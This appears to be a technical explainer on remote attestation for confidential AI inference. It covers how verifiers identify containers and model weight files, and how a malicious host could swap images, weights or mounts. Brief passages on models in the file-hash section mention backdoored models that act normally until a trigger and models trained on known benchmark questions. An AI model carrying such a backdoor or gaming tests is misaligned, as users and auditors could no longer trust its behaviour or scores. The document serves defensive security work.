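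Python 3.8 and later similarly let a program register audit hooks that run when Python compiles or executes code, including text that a script has downloaded and passed to `exec`. A small native module could hash that text and extend a PCR or RTMR 3 before the code runs, which would give `fetch.py`'s download an entry in the log. The verifier would still need a reference value for each piece of text, so this works best for a server that runs the same few pieces every time.

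## How are containers started after boot tied to the attestation?

A container packages a program with its interpreter, libraries and scripts, so a verifier who can identify the container has identified most of the code that is hard to record with IMA. But the inference server downloads the container's image from a registry, an online store of images, after measured boot has finished. The order to start the container often comes from Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines and starts them in groups called pods. Kubernetes runs outside the confidential VM, and the adversary may control it.

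### What the verifier has to identify

A container image consists of layers, which are archives of files, and a manifest, a short document that lists the hashes of the layers and of the image's settings. The image digest is the hash of the manifest. Changing any file changes its layer's hash, which changes the manifest and the digest, so the 32-byte digest identifies the whole image.

An image's publisher can move a tag such as `latest` to a different image at any time. NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes a case involving Trustee, an open-source verifier for confidential VMs. The startup file in Trustee 0.21.0 refers to its three images by the tag `latest`, so someone who downloads that release gets whatever images carry the tag that day, and they don't match the release. NVIDIA tells users to edit the file before starting Trustee and lists the digests of the correct images.

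Even the right image can do harm if the host controls how it starts.

| What the host might choose | Possible attack on the inference server | Does the image digest cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Start a server that copies the weights elsewhere | Yes |
| Command and arguments | Start the approved Python with a different script | Only the default command, which the host can override |
| Environment variables | Set `LD_PRELOAD`, which makes programs load an extra library | Only the defaults |
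| Mounts | Put a folder of altered modules in place of the approved one | No |
| Later commands | Open a shell in the running container and read the weights | No |

### Confidential Containers: a policy fixed at launch

Confidential Containers is an open-source project that runs each pod in its own confidential VM. It builds on Kata Containers, which puts pods in ordinary VMs. With Kata alone, the host pulls the container image and shares its files with the guest. *Confidential Containers Self-assessment* (Ylinen and Feldman-Fizthum, 2024) explains that this would expose the image to the untrusted host, so in Confidential Containers the guest pulls and unpacks the image itself.

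The host still directs the work by sending requests to the Kata agent, a program in the guest. Kulke's *Policing a Sandbox* lists at least a dozen requests for a pod with one web server. They include requests to copy files into the guest and to create and start two containers, the web server and a small helper that Kubernetes adds to every pod.

The Kata agent checks each request against a policy, which reaches the guest in a file called init-data. The same file holds the address of the service that releases secrets. Confidential Containers' *Init-Data* describes the process:

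1. The pod's owner writes a policy that lists the permitted image digests, puts it in the init-data file and attaches the file to the pod's description.
2. At launch, the host puts the file's hash in the host-set configuration field, and the pod does not start if the file that reaches the guest doesn't match.
3. The host asks the Kata agent to create a container, and the agent refuses unless the policy allows the image.
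4. When the container needs a secret, the verifier checks the hardware report, including the init-data hash, before the key service releases it.

Imamura describes three links that let the verifier infer which container image is running without receiving a measurement of the image itself. The launch digest identifies the guest software, including the program that applies the policy. The host-set field identifies the policy, and the policy contains the image digest. The second and third links depend on the first, since altered guest software could accept the right policy and then ignore it.

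The init-data file specifies its own hash function, and Red Hat points out that whoever computes the reference value must use the same function.

On platforms that rely on a vTPM, the guest extends PCR 8 with the hash of the init-data after launch. The guest has no launch-time value to check the init-data against, so it can't detect a substituted policy by itself. The verifier will find the wrong value in PCR 8 and withhold its secrets, but unapproved containers may already be running.

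Kulke also considers a simpler design, in which a program in the guest keeps the hash in its own memory and adds it to the evidence later. A malicious container might escape its confinement and change the hash, so the owner would have to trust that no container could ever escape. By contrast, even an escaped container can't alter a field fixed at launch or undo an extend.

### What a policy can miss

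The project's example policy blocks container creation by default, except from one web server image, which it lists by digest. But it checks only the image, so the host could start that image with a different command or environment.

The exception would also allow a request that adds an unapproved storage entry alongside the approved image, because the rule begins with `some storage in input.storages`, which requires only one entry to match. Kulke's version uses `every`, which requires all entries to match. The project recommends `genpolicy`, a tool that writes a fuller policy from the pod's description, and advises owners to review the result.

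Contrast generates stricter policies. According to Edgeless Systems' *Policies*, they fix the image, its command and its arguments, and forbid unexpected environment variables. They also stop the host from running further commands in a container or sending it input. Three gaps remain:

- The host can start the containers in any order or leave some out. This matters if, for example, one of them is supposed to filter the network traffic of the others.
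- The host can omit an environment variable that the owner specified.
- Nothing checks the contents of mounted volumes other than the container's root file system. The host could therefore change a settings file that Kubernetes mounts into an approved container.

The owner has to generate the policy on a trusted machine, since anyone who can tamper with the policy on that machine can approve their own image. Anyone with permission to view the pod's description can also read the policy, so it shouldn't contain passwords that the program takes from environment variables.

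Kulke (2025), in *Measurement and Attestation Schemes for Container Sandboxes*, explains that a policy could not require one container to start before another, because policies were stateless and the agent evaluated each request separately. Developers were working on policies that take earlier requests into account. They also have to follow every change to Kata's requests, because a new kind of request could give the host a new way into the virtual machine.

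### Does Confidential Containers attest the image?

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* that Confidential Containers attests the guest's operating system but can't show which container image is running. The reason they give is that measuring large images into an RTMR would be too slow.

No register holds a hash of the image, but if the policy lists digests, the verifier can still establish which images the guest will accept. Kulke described this arrangement in 2024, when the project had just released version 0.10.0, and Yang and colleagues tested version 0.15.0. In May 2026, CNCF's *Automating Confidential Containers (CoCo) infrastructure with Kyverno* also listed the image policy among the settings that remote attestation verifies. The size of an image doesn't prevent it from being measured into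 an RTMR, because the register takes only a 48-byte hash, and software that pulls an image by digest already has to hash the data to check it.

The criticism does apply to deployments with looser policies. Red Hat's *Configure*, a guide to running Confidential Containers on OpenShift, warns customers not to use the permissive default policy in production. Its sample policy blocks commands from outside, such as opening a shell in a running container. But it allows every request to pull an image or to create and start a container, and it doesn't specify any image. The sample pod uses an image tagged `latest`. Confirming that this policy is active therefore doesn't establish what is running.

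Red Hat's developers called the permissive default a significant risk. In *Implement 'Secure by Default' Kata Agent Policy for all CoCo Deployments*, they planned a stricter default and marked the work as done for version 1.11. The plan's requirements cover outside commands and access to logs but don't mention restricting images. The guide, whose examples use version 1.12, still warns about a permissive default.

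| Policy in the guest | What the verifier learns about the image |
|---|---|
| Permissive | Nothing |
| Blocks outside commands only | Nothing |
| Requires a signature, an optional setting in Red Hat's guide | Someone with an approved key signed it |
| Lists image digests | It is one of the listed images |
| Generated by Contrast | It is the image in the pod's description, with the specified command |

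Even the strictest policy shows only what the guest would have allowed. To learn which containers actually started, the verifier needs a record.

### An agent that measures each image

In the second design, a program in the guest hashes each image, extends a register with the result and then starts the container. Google Cloud's Confidential Space service works this way. It is meant for organizations that want to combine their data without trusting each other or the machine's operator.

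Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview* describes a launcher that downloads the image and measures the container and its configuration into a PCR. The launcher is on a disk protected by dm-verity, so measured boot identifies it. It stores the image on a partition encrypted with a new key at each boot, which makes it hard for the operator to change the image after the measurement. The operator can make the launcher run a different image, but the event log will then show the wrong image, so the container can't get the data owners' keys. The launcher runs one container and then stops, which keeps the log short.

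This version relies on Google's vTPM, so all the participants have to trust Google. A later version uses TDX, and Google hired the security company NCC Group to examine it. *Confidential Space Security Assessment* (Pey, Gazdag and Costa, 2025) describes a setup in which Intel's verification service checks the quote and issues a token containing the image digest. Amazon's cloud, which holds the data, grants access only if the token meets the data owner's conditions. Google still signs the reference values that Intel's service uses.

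The reviewers found no major vulnerabilities but identified a mistake that data owners could easily make. Confidential Space has a debug version that lets the operator log in. If the data owner's conditions require the right image digest but not the production version of Confidential Space, the approved container can run in the debug version. The operator can then log in, steal the token and use it to get the data. Checking a container's digest is therefore of little value unless the verifier also checks the guest it runs in.

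If data owners approve images by exact digest, they have to change their conditions for every new release. Google therefore also lets them approve the key that signs the images. However, an old release with a known flaw would still have a valid signature, as with signed files in IMA.

On TDX, an agent can extend RTMR 3 in the same way. Dan Middleton cited Intel's Attested Containers as an example in the discussion of Ortiz's 2024 proposal, *tsm*.

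Confidential Containers could have recorded the host's requests like this instead of using a policy. Kulke gives two reasons why the project didn't. First, not all confidential VMs have runtime registers. Second, Kubernetes adds unpredictable details, such as environment variables with the addresses of other services, so the hash of a request may differ each time even when nothing is wrong. A policy can allow those variables to vary. However, Kulke thinks a policy may not be enough for servers that run for months, and that continuous measurement would help detect changes.

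### Why IMA's log suits containers badly

A verifier who relies on an agent's records has to trust the agent. Bottomley, replying to Middleton, mentioned a proposal for Keylime in which IMA measures the files in containers, so that the verifier has to trust only the kernel. This approach gets difficult when several containers share a VM, because they also share its kernel, IMA log and PCR 10.

Suppose the inference server runs one container for a hospital and another for a bank. Both contain a file that the log may list as `/usr/bin/python3`, because each container has its own root folder. If the hashes differ, the log doesn't show which hash belongs to which container. If the hashes and paths are the same, IMA drops the second entry as a duplicate, and the log doesn't show that the second container ran Python.

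The hospital's verifier also needs the bank's entries, because replay fails without them. The hospital can learn from those entries which programs the bank runs, including any with known flaws. It must also decide whether to accept files it has no reference values for.

As a remedy, *Container-IMA* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2019) proposes a modified IMA that divides the log by container and gives each container its own software register, which the TPM protects. The hospital's verifier can then replay the hospital's part of the log without seeing the bank's file names. Because the kernel decides which container each entry belongs to, an intruder who controls the kernel could still falsify new entries.

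Confidential Containers avoids the problem by giving each pod its own VM, and therefore its own kernel and log, but this takes more memory.

### dstack-capsule: several pods in one VM

Yang and colleagues, who work at the electronics company OPPO and at Phala, a developer of confidential-computing software, published dstack-capsule in June 2026. It runs several pods in one TDX machine and attests each of them separately. They decided against extending RTMR 3 for every pod for three reasons:

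- Pods start and stop all the time, so the register's value would keep changing.
- A verifier would need the complete history of the pods that the machine had admitted.
- The log would grow without limit, which they consider contrary to the purpose of an append-only register.

The first two are real drawbacks, and the second also raises the hospital's privacy problem. The third is a weaker objection because IMA extends one PCR thousands of times on an ordinary server, and a verifier can record where it stopped in the log. Leaving pods out of the register also means that later quotes contain no trace of a malicious pod that ran earlier.

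In dstack-capsule, RTMR 3 describes only the platform, and each pod's identity goes into the report data:

1. At boot, an agent extends RTMR 3 with its configuration, its public key and identifiers for the machine.
2. The machine starts the system components that need special privileges, such as those for storage and networking.
3. The cluster's controller then triggers what the paper calls a privilege fuse. The agent sets an internal flag and writes a marker file to disk. From then on, it extends RTMR 3 no further and rejects any new pod that asks for special privileges, such as access to the VM's own folders.
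4. For an ordinary pod, the agent puts the pod's description into a standard form and hashes it. The hash covers the listed images, commands, environment variables and volumes.
5. When a program in the pod asks for a quote, the agent learns from the kernel which pod the program belongs to. It hashes together the pod's identifier, the hash of its description, its workload name and any data from the caller, such as a nonce. The result goes into the report data.

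After the usual checks of the quote, the registers and the log for RTMR 3, the verifier computes the expected hash of the pod's description and confirms that it matches the report data.

### How much the pod's identity proves

After the third step, the agent stops extending RTMR 3. Yang and colleagues describe the register as frozen, but the freeze exists only in software, so any root process in the VM can still extend it. An unexpected extend would cause a denial of service by making every pod on the machine fail attestation.

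A better option for an intruder with root access is to leave RTMR 3 alone and request a quote whose report data describes an approved pod. The signature and all the registers will be correct. The design therefore depends on keeping every pod from gaining root access to the VM. To do this, it uses Sysbox, which lets a program be root inside its container while the VM's kernel treats it as an ordinary user. The pods still share that kernel, so a kernel flaw that one pod can exploit endangers them all. In Confidential Containers, an attacker who exploits the same flaw controls only one pod's VM. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a shared VM exposes more pods to a successful attack, and that pod identity depends on a trustworthy agent.

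The marker file keeps a restarted machine from returning to the stage that admits privileged pods, but the host could bypass it by restoring a copy of the disk from before the agent wrote the file. The paper does not describe a defense against this. A careful verifier would require the log for RTMR 3 to show that the agent triggered the fuse in the current boot.

In dstack-capsule, the hash of the pod's description identifies an image's content only if the description refers to the image by digest. The same is true of a Confidential Containers policy. If the description uses a tag, the hash covers only the text of the tag, so the registry could deliver a different image without changing the pod's attested identity. The hash also doesn't cover files in mounted volumes, because the description contains a volume's name but not a hash of its contents.

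### What the tests measured

Three of the tests checked whether attestation worked. Quotes from three pods with different images and settings all verified and contained the right identities. A program that tried to pass as another pod got a quote with its real identity. RTMR 3 did not change while the machine started 20 pods after the fuse.

Any further extend changes the value of an append-only register. Yang and colleagues mistakenly believed that such a register is bound to stay the same, so they considered a test with 50 pods unnecessary. The test shows that their agent stopped extending the register, but it does not rule out that something else could extend it.

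The performance comparison with Confidential Containers 0.15.0 used VMs with 64 GB of memory and 16 virtual processors. Startup times are averages of five runs with a tiny cached image, and memory figures come from idle pods. The quote time is the average of 20 requests after three warm-up requests.

| | dstack-capsule | Confidential Containers |
|---|---|---|
| Time to start a pod | 6.25 seconds | 8.85 seconds |
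| Memory for the platform | 793 MB per VM, plus about 2 MB per idle pod | About 2,075 MB per pod |
| Idle pods in 64 GB | 86 | About 30 |
| Time to produce a quote | 24 milliseconds | Not reported |

Kubernetes limited dstack-capsule to 86 pods, because it allowed 110 per machine and system components took up the other 24. Memory was not the limit, since the VM was using only 1.1 GB at that point.

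The memory comparison probably overstates the difference. The figure for Confidential Containers is close to 2,048 MB, the default size of a Kata VM, which operators can change. The application can use part of that memory, and an application that needs 1 GB would add about 1 GB to a dstack-capsule machine too, so the saving per pod would be far less than a thousandfold.

The hardware is also uncertain. The paper lists the processors as Intel's Ice Lake, but Intel introduced TDX in the next generation, Sapphire Rapids, so at least that detail must be wrong. Yang and colleagues did not test the encrypted network and disks, because their virtual machines shared one network card and used disk files that would have given misleading results. How much those protections reduce performance on a busy server is therefore unknown.

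Sharing a VM saves the most memory when an organization runs many small pods. A large language model server needs far more memory for its weights than for a guest kernel, so running it in its own VM adds relatively little to the total.

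## How can a verifier know which model files were loaded?

Approving a container does not establish which model an inference server runs. Operators often leave the weights, the numbers a model learned in training, out of the container image because they are large, and the server downloads them when it starts. The kernel treats the weights as data, so an execute-only IMA policy does not record them. Because they determine how the server answers prompts, a host that can swap them can change the answers without altering any program.

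*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cites research on backdoored models, which behave normally until an input contains a trigger that the attacker chose. It also cites the case of an intern who sabotaged internal models at ByteDance. The files that come with the weights need the same protection as the weights themselves.

| File | Purpose | What a malicious substitute could do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold what the model learned | Give harmful answers only when a trigger appears |
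| Tokenizer | Turns text into the numbers the model reads, and turns its output back into text | Make the model read different words from those the user typed |
| Configuration | Sets the model's structure and how it generates text | Switch off or weaken part of the model |
| Adapter | Adjusts a base model for one task | Change the model's behavior with a comparatively small file |

Loading some weight files can also run code. PyTorch's traditional format uses Python's pickle module, which can execute commands while it reads a file, so a server should check the hash before parsing the file.

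### How long hashing takes

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) reports hashing times on a TDX machine, using measurement code written in Python. Hashing Llama-3.1-8B, a 15 GB model, with SHA-256 took about 27 seconds, or roughly 0.55 GB per second. At that rate, one terabyte would take about 30 minutes. A faster program running at 2 GB per second would still take about 8 minutes.

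A server can hash the weights faster by splitting them into chunks, hashing each chunk on a separate core, and then hashing the list of results. Extra cores don't speed up an ordinary SHA-256 hash, because each step depends on the result of the previous one. With 16 cores at 0.55 GB per second each, hashing a terabyte in chunks would take just under two minutes if the storage could deliver about 9 GB per second. Reading a terabyte from a disk that delivers 2 GB per second takes 500 seconds, and the server can hash the chunks as they arrive, so hashing adds little time.

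A hash tree uses much smaller blocks and combines their hashes in pairs until one, the root, remains. dm-verity uses a similar tree. A terabyte contains about 122 million blocks of 8,192 bytes, and if one changes, the server can update the root with 28 hash computations instead of rehashing everything. The root differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256 hash, so the publisher and the verifier must agree on the block size and the shape of the tree.

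Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, builds the tree on a GPU, where thousands of threads each hash one block. Hashing GPT2-XL, a model with about 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds on a CPU. Sentry was up to 269 times faster with SHA-3, but at most 30 times faster with SHA-256, which modern CPUs accelerate with special instructions. Both figures compare a parallel hash on the GPU with a sequential one on the CPU, so a CPU program that also hashed blocks in parallel would narrow the gap.

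### The bytes checked and the bytes used

An inference server might hash the file `/models/weights.bin`, confirm that the hash matches the approved value, and pass the path to its inference engine. If another process replaces the file before the engine opens that path, the engine loads unchecked weights. Likewise, the host can supply different data when the kernel reads the disk a second time.

Memory mapping can extend this gap for as long as the server runs. A program can address all of a mapped file at once, but the kernel reads each part from disk only when the program needs it. The kernel may also drop a part to free memory and then read it again. A malicious host could therefore supply the approved bytes during the check and altered bytes later.

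The simplest remedy is to copy the file into the VM's protected memory, hash that copy, and give the same copy to the engine. This needs enough memory for the whole model.

PAL\*M has to handle training datasets that don't fit in memory and that the training program reads in random order. It hashes each record as the program uses it, together with the record's position in the dataset. It then multiplies the hashes together as numbers, keeping the remainder after division by a large prime. The result doesn't depend on the order in which the program reads the records. Including the position prevents the host from passing off one record as another without changing the result.

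The method's share of the total time depends on how much other work each record needs. When Chantasantitam and colleagues trained GPT-2 on a large collection of books, the method took 5.6% of the total time, compared with 0.014% for hashing the dataset once in memory. When they calculated statistics on the same dataset, which takes little work per record, it took 42.5%. They expect the method to work for memory-mapped weights too, but they tested it only on datasets. The method also detects tampering late, because the program has already used an altered record by the time the verifier sees the final product.

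### A loader that never reopens the files

Li and colleagues, whose verifier withheld a key after a boot menu update, also built a loader that closes this gap. Their service combines a public base model with a private adapter. The adapter's owner wants to keep the adapter secret, and the client wants to keep the prompts secret. Neither trusts the cloud company that runs the machine, so each checks the TDX quote and boot log over a separate encrypted connection.

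Loading works like this:

1. The machine starts from a measured initial RAM disk that contains the service program, OpenVINO (Intel's inference library) and a manifest for the model package.
2. The service reads the base weights, tokenizer and configuration into memory, and compares the hash of each with its approved value.
3. The adapter's owner approves the machine and sends the decryption key. The service decrypts the adapter in memory and never writes the result to disk.
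4. The service checks the adapter's hash and structure, including the names and dimensions of its tensors, the arrays of numbers it consists of. For the smallest model, the adapter has 392 tensors across 28 layers.
5. The service passes the verified bytes directly to OpenVINO, which doesn't open any of the paths again.
6. The client approves the machine and sends prompts.

The machine also has swapping turned off, so the kernel can't move verified weights out to the host's disk and read them back.

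For each of three models, the researchers tampered with the package in four ways, giving it a wrong identifier, hash, key or size. The service rejected every tampered package before it reported that it was ready. These tests ran on a local computer instead of the TDX machines. The loader is designed to prevent a file from being swapped after it is checked and before it is used, but none of the tests attempted such a swap.

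An adapter can pass every hash check and still have no effect. LoRA, the type of adapter in this study, changes the output of a layer as follows:

output = *W*h + λ*B*(*A*h)

Here *h* is the layer's input, *W* holds the base weights, *A* and *B* are the adapter's two small matrices, and λ is a scaling factor. If a bug or a wrong setting makes λ zero, the adapter's term disappears and the client gets answers from the base model alone. Li and colleagues ran the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models with the adapter enabled (λ = 2), disabled, and attached with λ = 0. Enabling it changed the outputs, while the other two settings gave identical text. The comparison used only two prompts and shows that the adapter was active in those runs, but not how well it worked.

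The researchers also checked that their loader left the models' answers unchanged. They compared the protected service with an ordinary inference process on the same TDX machine, using 400 dialogue turns, 100 dialogue summaries and 32 sets of meeting minutes. For all three models, every output matched token for token.

| On the machine with 32 GB of memory | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
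|---|---|---|---|
| Average request to the protected service | 1.824 s | 6.837 s | 11.066 s |
| Same request to the ordinary process | 1.593 s | 6.567 s | 10.803 s |
| Difference | 0.231 s | 0.270 s | 0.263 s |
| From receiving the adapter's key to being ready | 9.4 s | 19.2 s | 29.0 s |

The extra time per request hardly depends on the model's size, because nearly all of it comes from the network connection and the security protocol, which are outside the inference process. It does not include hashing the weights, which happens once at startup.

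Running the model on a CPU slows it down far more than protecting it does. In a separate test with different inference software, the 8-billion-parameter model took 15.1 seconds per dialogue turn on the TDX machine and 0.41 seconds on a confidential GPU. The two also gave different outputs on 4 of the 400 turns, although the model files were the same. A verifier that identified a model by its answers would therefore raise false alarms, and it could miss altered weights that gave the usual answers to its test prompts.

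### Where the server can record the hash

According to Imamura, a measured server can put the hash of its weights in the report data, an RTMR or an IMA log. These options differ in what they preserve and in what computes the hash.

| Place | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Report data | Each quote can combine the current model's hash with a fresh nonce | A model that ran earlier leaves no trace |
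| RTMR 3 | Earlier models stay in the record until the machine restarts | The verifier needs a log, and other software may share the register |
| IMA log | The kernel hashes the file without the server's help | The policy has to cover the file, and if the weights are encrypted, IMA hashes only the encrypted version |

If the server has separate hashes for the weights, tokenizer, configuration and adapter, it can put a hash of the list of these hashes in the report data and send the list with the quote.

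The verifier can trust a model file's hash in the report data or the RTMR only if it can identify the server that supplied the hash and someone has checked that this server hashes the same bytes it uses. The same conditions apply to an agent that measures containers. With IMA, the kernel computes the hash, but the verifier still needs to know which server is running because the log doesn't show which program opened the file.

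The server can also refuse to load the wrong model. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) does this in CORDE, a system that mainly records any user data that leaves a confidential VM. CORDE's attested container image contains the expected hashes of the weights, tokenizer and configuration. A startup program checks the downloaded files against these hashes before vLLM, a widely used inference server, may load them. A verifier who recognizes the image therefore knows which model it accepts, without a separate measurement of the weights. Each new model requires a new image and a new reference value. Because vLLM reads the files after this check, they also need to stay somewhere the host can't change them, such as the VM's encrypted memory.

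### Hashing at startup or for every proof

Hashing a model's weights for every question would take too long on a busy server. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, describe a system that lets several parties ask a language model about private data that they may not see themselves. The system hashes the base weights and adapter only once, at startup, using the copy in the VM's protected memory, and signs the result. This took 58 to 65 seconds for three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each answer, the system signs a statement that links the model's hash to the instructions, the input and the output.

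The system creates its own signing key in protected memory and has the hardware certify that key once, because having the hardware sign every statement would be slow. In one set of tests, hardware signatures added 0.07% to 0.13% to the running time, while signatures with the system's own key added 0.003% to 0.005%.

A single hardware signature can also cover several parties' answers. With four parties, the system hashes each party's question and answer, combines the hashes in a tree, and has the hardware sign the root. The third party receives the fourth party's hash and the combined hash of the first two. It can then recompute the root and check the signature without seeing anyone else's question or answer.

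The signing key is also a weak point, because an intruder who copied it could sign statements linking the approved model's hash to any answer for as long as verifiers accepted the key.

PAL\*M hashes the model and tokenizer again for each proof, along with the question and the answer, and includes the GPU's attestation. For a single question to Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the total time from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds. One proof for a session of 50 questions raised it from 227 to 256 seconds. Chantasantitam and colleagues report overheads of 66% and 11%, but these are shares of the total time with measurement. Relative to the time without measurement, the increases are 198% and 13%. Hashing the weights takes about 27 seconds in both cases, so one proof for a whole session adds much less time per question.

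If the weights are hashed only once, at startup, the verifier has to trust the server and its kernel to keep them unchanged afterward. More frequent hashing gives an intruder less time to alter the weights unnoticed.

### Hashes of secret weights

Anyone can download a public model, compute its hash and test how it behaves, but only the owner can do this when the weights are secret. The owner can publish the hash, but a user who sees it in a quote learns only that the server has loaded some file with that hash. The hash still helps the user detect changes, because a new quote would contain a different hash if the provider quietly replaced the model with a cheaper one.

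The hash can also reveal more than the owner intends. Imamura notes that a hash hides its input only if nobody can guess the input. If a company sells access to a "proprietary" model that is really an unmodified public one, anyone can discover this by comparing the hashes.

Imamura proposes auditing secret weights the same way as proprietary source code. An auditing program runs in a confidential VM with a confidential GPU and receives the weights. It hashes them, runs a benchmark, and obtains a signed report containing both the hash and the score. The benchmark could test, for example, how well the model resists malicious instructions hidden in a prompt. Later, the inference server reports the hash of the weights it has loaded. If the two hashes match and the verifier recognizes both programs, the score applies to the loaded weights. The verifier never sees the weights. This part of the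 design has not been built, since the prototype audits only Python code.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a system that checks model weights and tested it with Llama-3.1-8B in AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's isolated virtual machines. Their program publishes a signed statement linking the benchmark result to the hashes of the model, test code and test data. When the provider later loads a model to serve users, the program compares that model's hash with the one in the statement and stops if they differ. Users also receive a signed statement that links the model's hash and audit result to their own prompt and answer.

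The enclave had no GPU and little memory, so the researchers used a version of the model with its weights rounded to 4 bits. This version scored 51.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the model scored 58.9% at higher precision on an ordinary GPU. Rounding makes a different model, with a different hash and possibly different behavior. The project can sign a statement that one set of weights came from rounding another, but this doesn't make the rounded model's scores valid for the original. Inference in the enclave ran at 1.84 tokens per second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens per second and $0.12 on the GPU.

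PAL\*M makes similar links for other steps in a model's history. Its proof of fine-tuning contains the hashes of the original model, the training data and the resulting model. A verifier can combine it with a proof of inference to learn that an answer came from a model trained on a particular dataset, even if both the model and the dataset are secret.

A good benchmark score is limited evidence of good behavior, even if the hash reliably ties the score to the model. A model with a backdoor can pass every test that doesn't contain the trigger. A developer who knows the questions can also train the model to answer them, which is one reason Schnabl and colleagues keep the test data secret from the model's provider.

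### Which model produced the answer?

A server may load two approved models, a large one and a small one that needs less compute, and choose between them for each request. The hashes of both are correct, but they don't show which model answered each request. A fault in the server, or an intruder, could send every request to the small model or overwrite the answers.

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, present EVOLVE, which produces evidence that a particular operation, such as inference with one model, ran and alone wrote the output. It uses a small monitor in the firmware of a TDX machine:

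1. Before deployment, a modified compiler changes the program so that it asks the monitor before most memory writes and before any function call whose destination isn't fixed in the code. Writes to a function's own temporary variables are exempt.
2. The user's request names a model. The monitor allows only that model's code, and any library code it shares with other models, to write to the area for the output.
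3. While the model runs, the monitor blocks attempts by other code to write the output. It also blocks any attempt to change the input or the monitor's own records.
4. At the end, the monitor puts the input, the output and four flags in the report data. The flags show whether the operation started, whether it finished, and whether any forbidden writes or calls occurred.

If a bug makes the small model try to write the answer to a request meant for the large one, the monitor blocks the write and the flag for memory writes shows a violation. An ordinary quote would not reveal the attempt, because it would still contain the correct hashes for both models.

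EVOLVE's rules do not prevent writes to the model's weights. An intruder who altered the large model's weights in memory could cause a wrong answer and leave all four flags intact, because the requested operation still ran and wrote the output. The prototype compiles its models into the measured program, so the measurement covers their initial weights but doesn't reveal later changes.

The tests used decision trees and small neural networks, the largest of which was 29 MB. On average, requests took 1.07 times as long as normal with decision trees and 2.13 times as long with neural networks. The program runs directly on the firmware, without an operating system. Language models usually need a GPU, whose drivers need a kernel, and EVOLVE can't detect writes that the GPU makes to its own memory. Support for large language models is future work.

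### Weights in GPU memory

When a confidential VM uses a confidential GPU, the server copies the weights from the VM's memory to the GPU's. A hash taken in the VM covers the original weights but not the GPU's copy. The GPU's attestation doesn't identify the weights because it covers only the GPU's firmware and configuration. Encryption protects the transfer against the host, but a bug in the server could still copy the wrong data, and a compiled GPU kernel not recorded in any register could change the weights later.

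Sentry addresses part of this problem by hashing the copy of the model in GPU memory. PyTorch scatters a model's layers across that memory. Copying them into one continuous block would double the memory needed, so Sentry can use a table of addresses to hash each layer where it is. It can also report a separate hash for each layer, so a verifier can see which layers fine-tuning changed. Because the GPU hashes quickly, a server could repeat the check while it runs.

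Gan and Ghodsi assume that the computer running Sentry is trustworthy, and they tested Sentry on an ordinary workstation GPU. In a confidential VM, the verifier would need measurements of Sentry and the software that starts it, because an altered server could skip the check and report the approved hash.

The approved hash also has to match the weights as the GPU stores them. Inference engines often rearrange the weights, round them to fewer bits or divide them among several GPUs, so the bytes in GPU memory no longer match the published file. The operator can prepare reference hashes for the converted weights, but may need different hashes for each engine version and GPU arrangement. Alternatively, the server can hash the original file in protected memory, but the verifier then has to trust the measured engine to convert it correctly.
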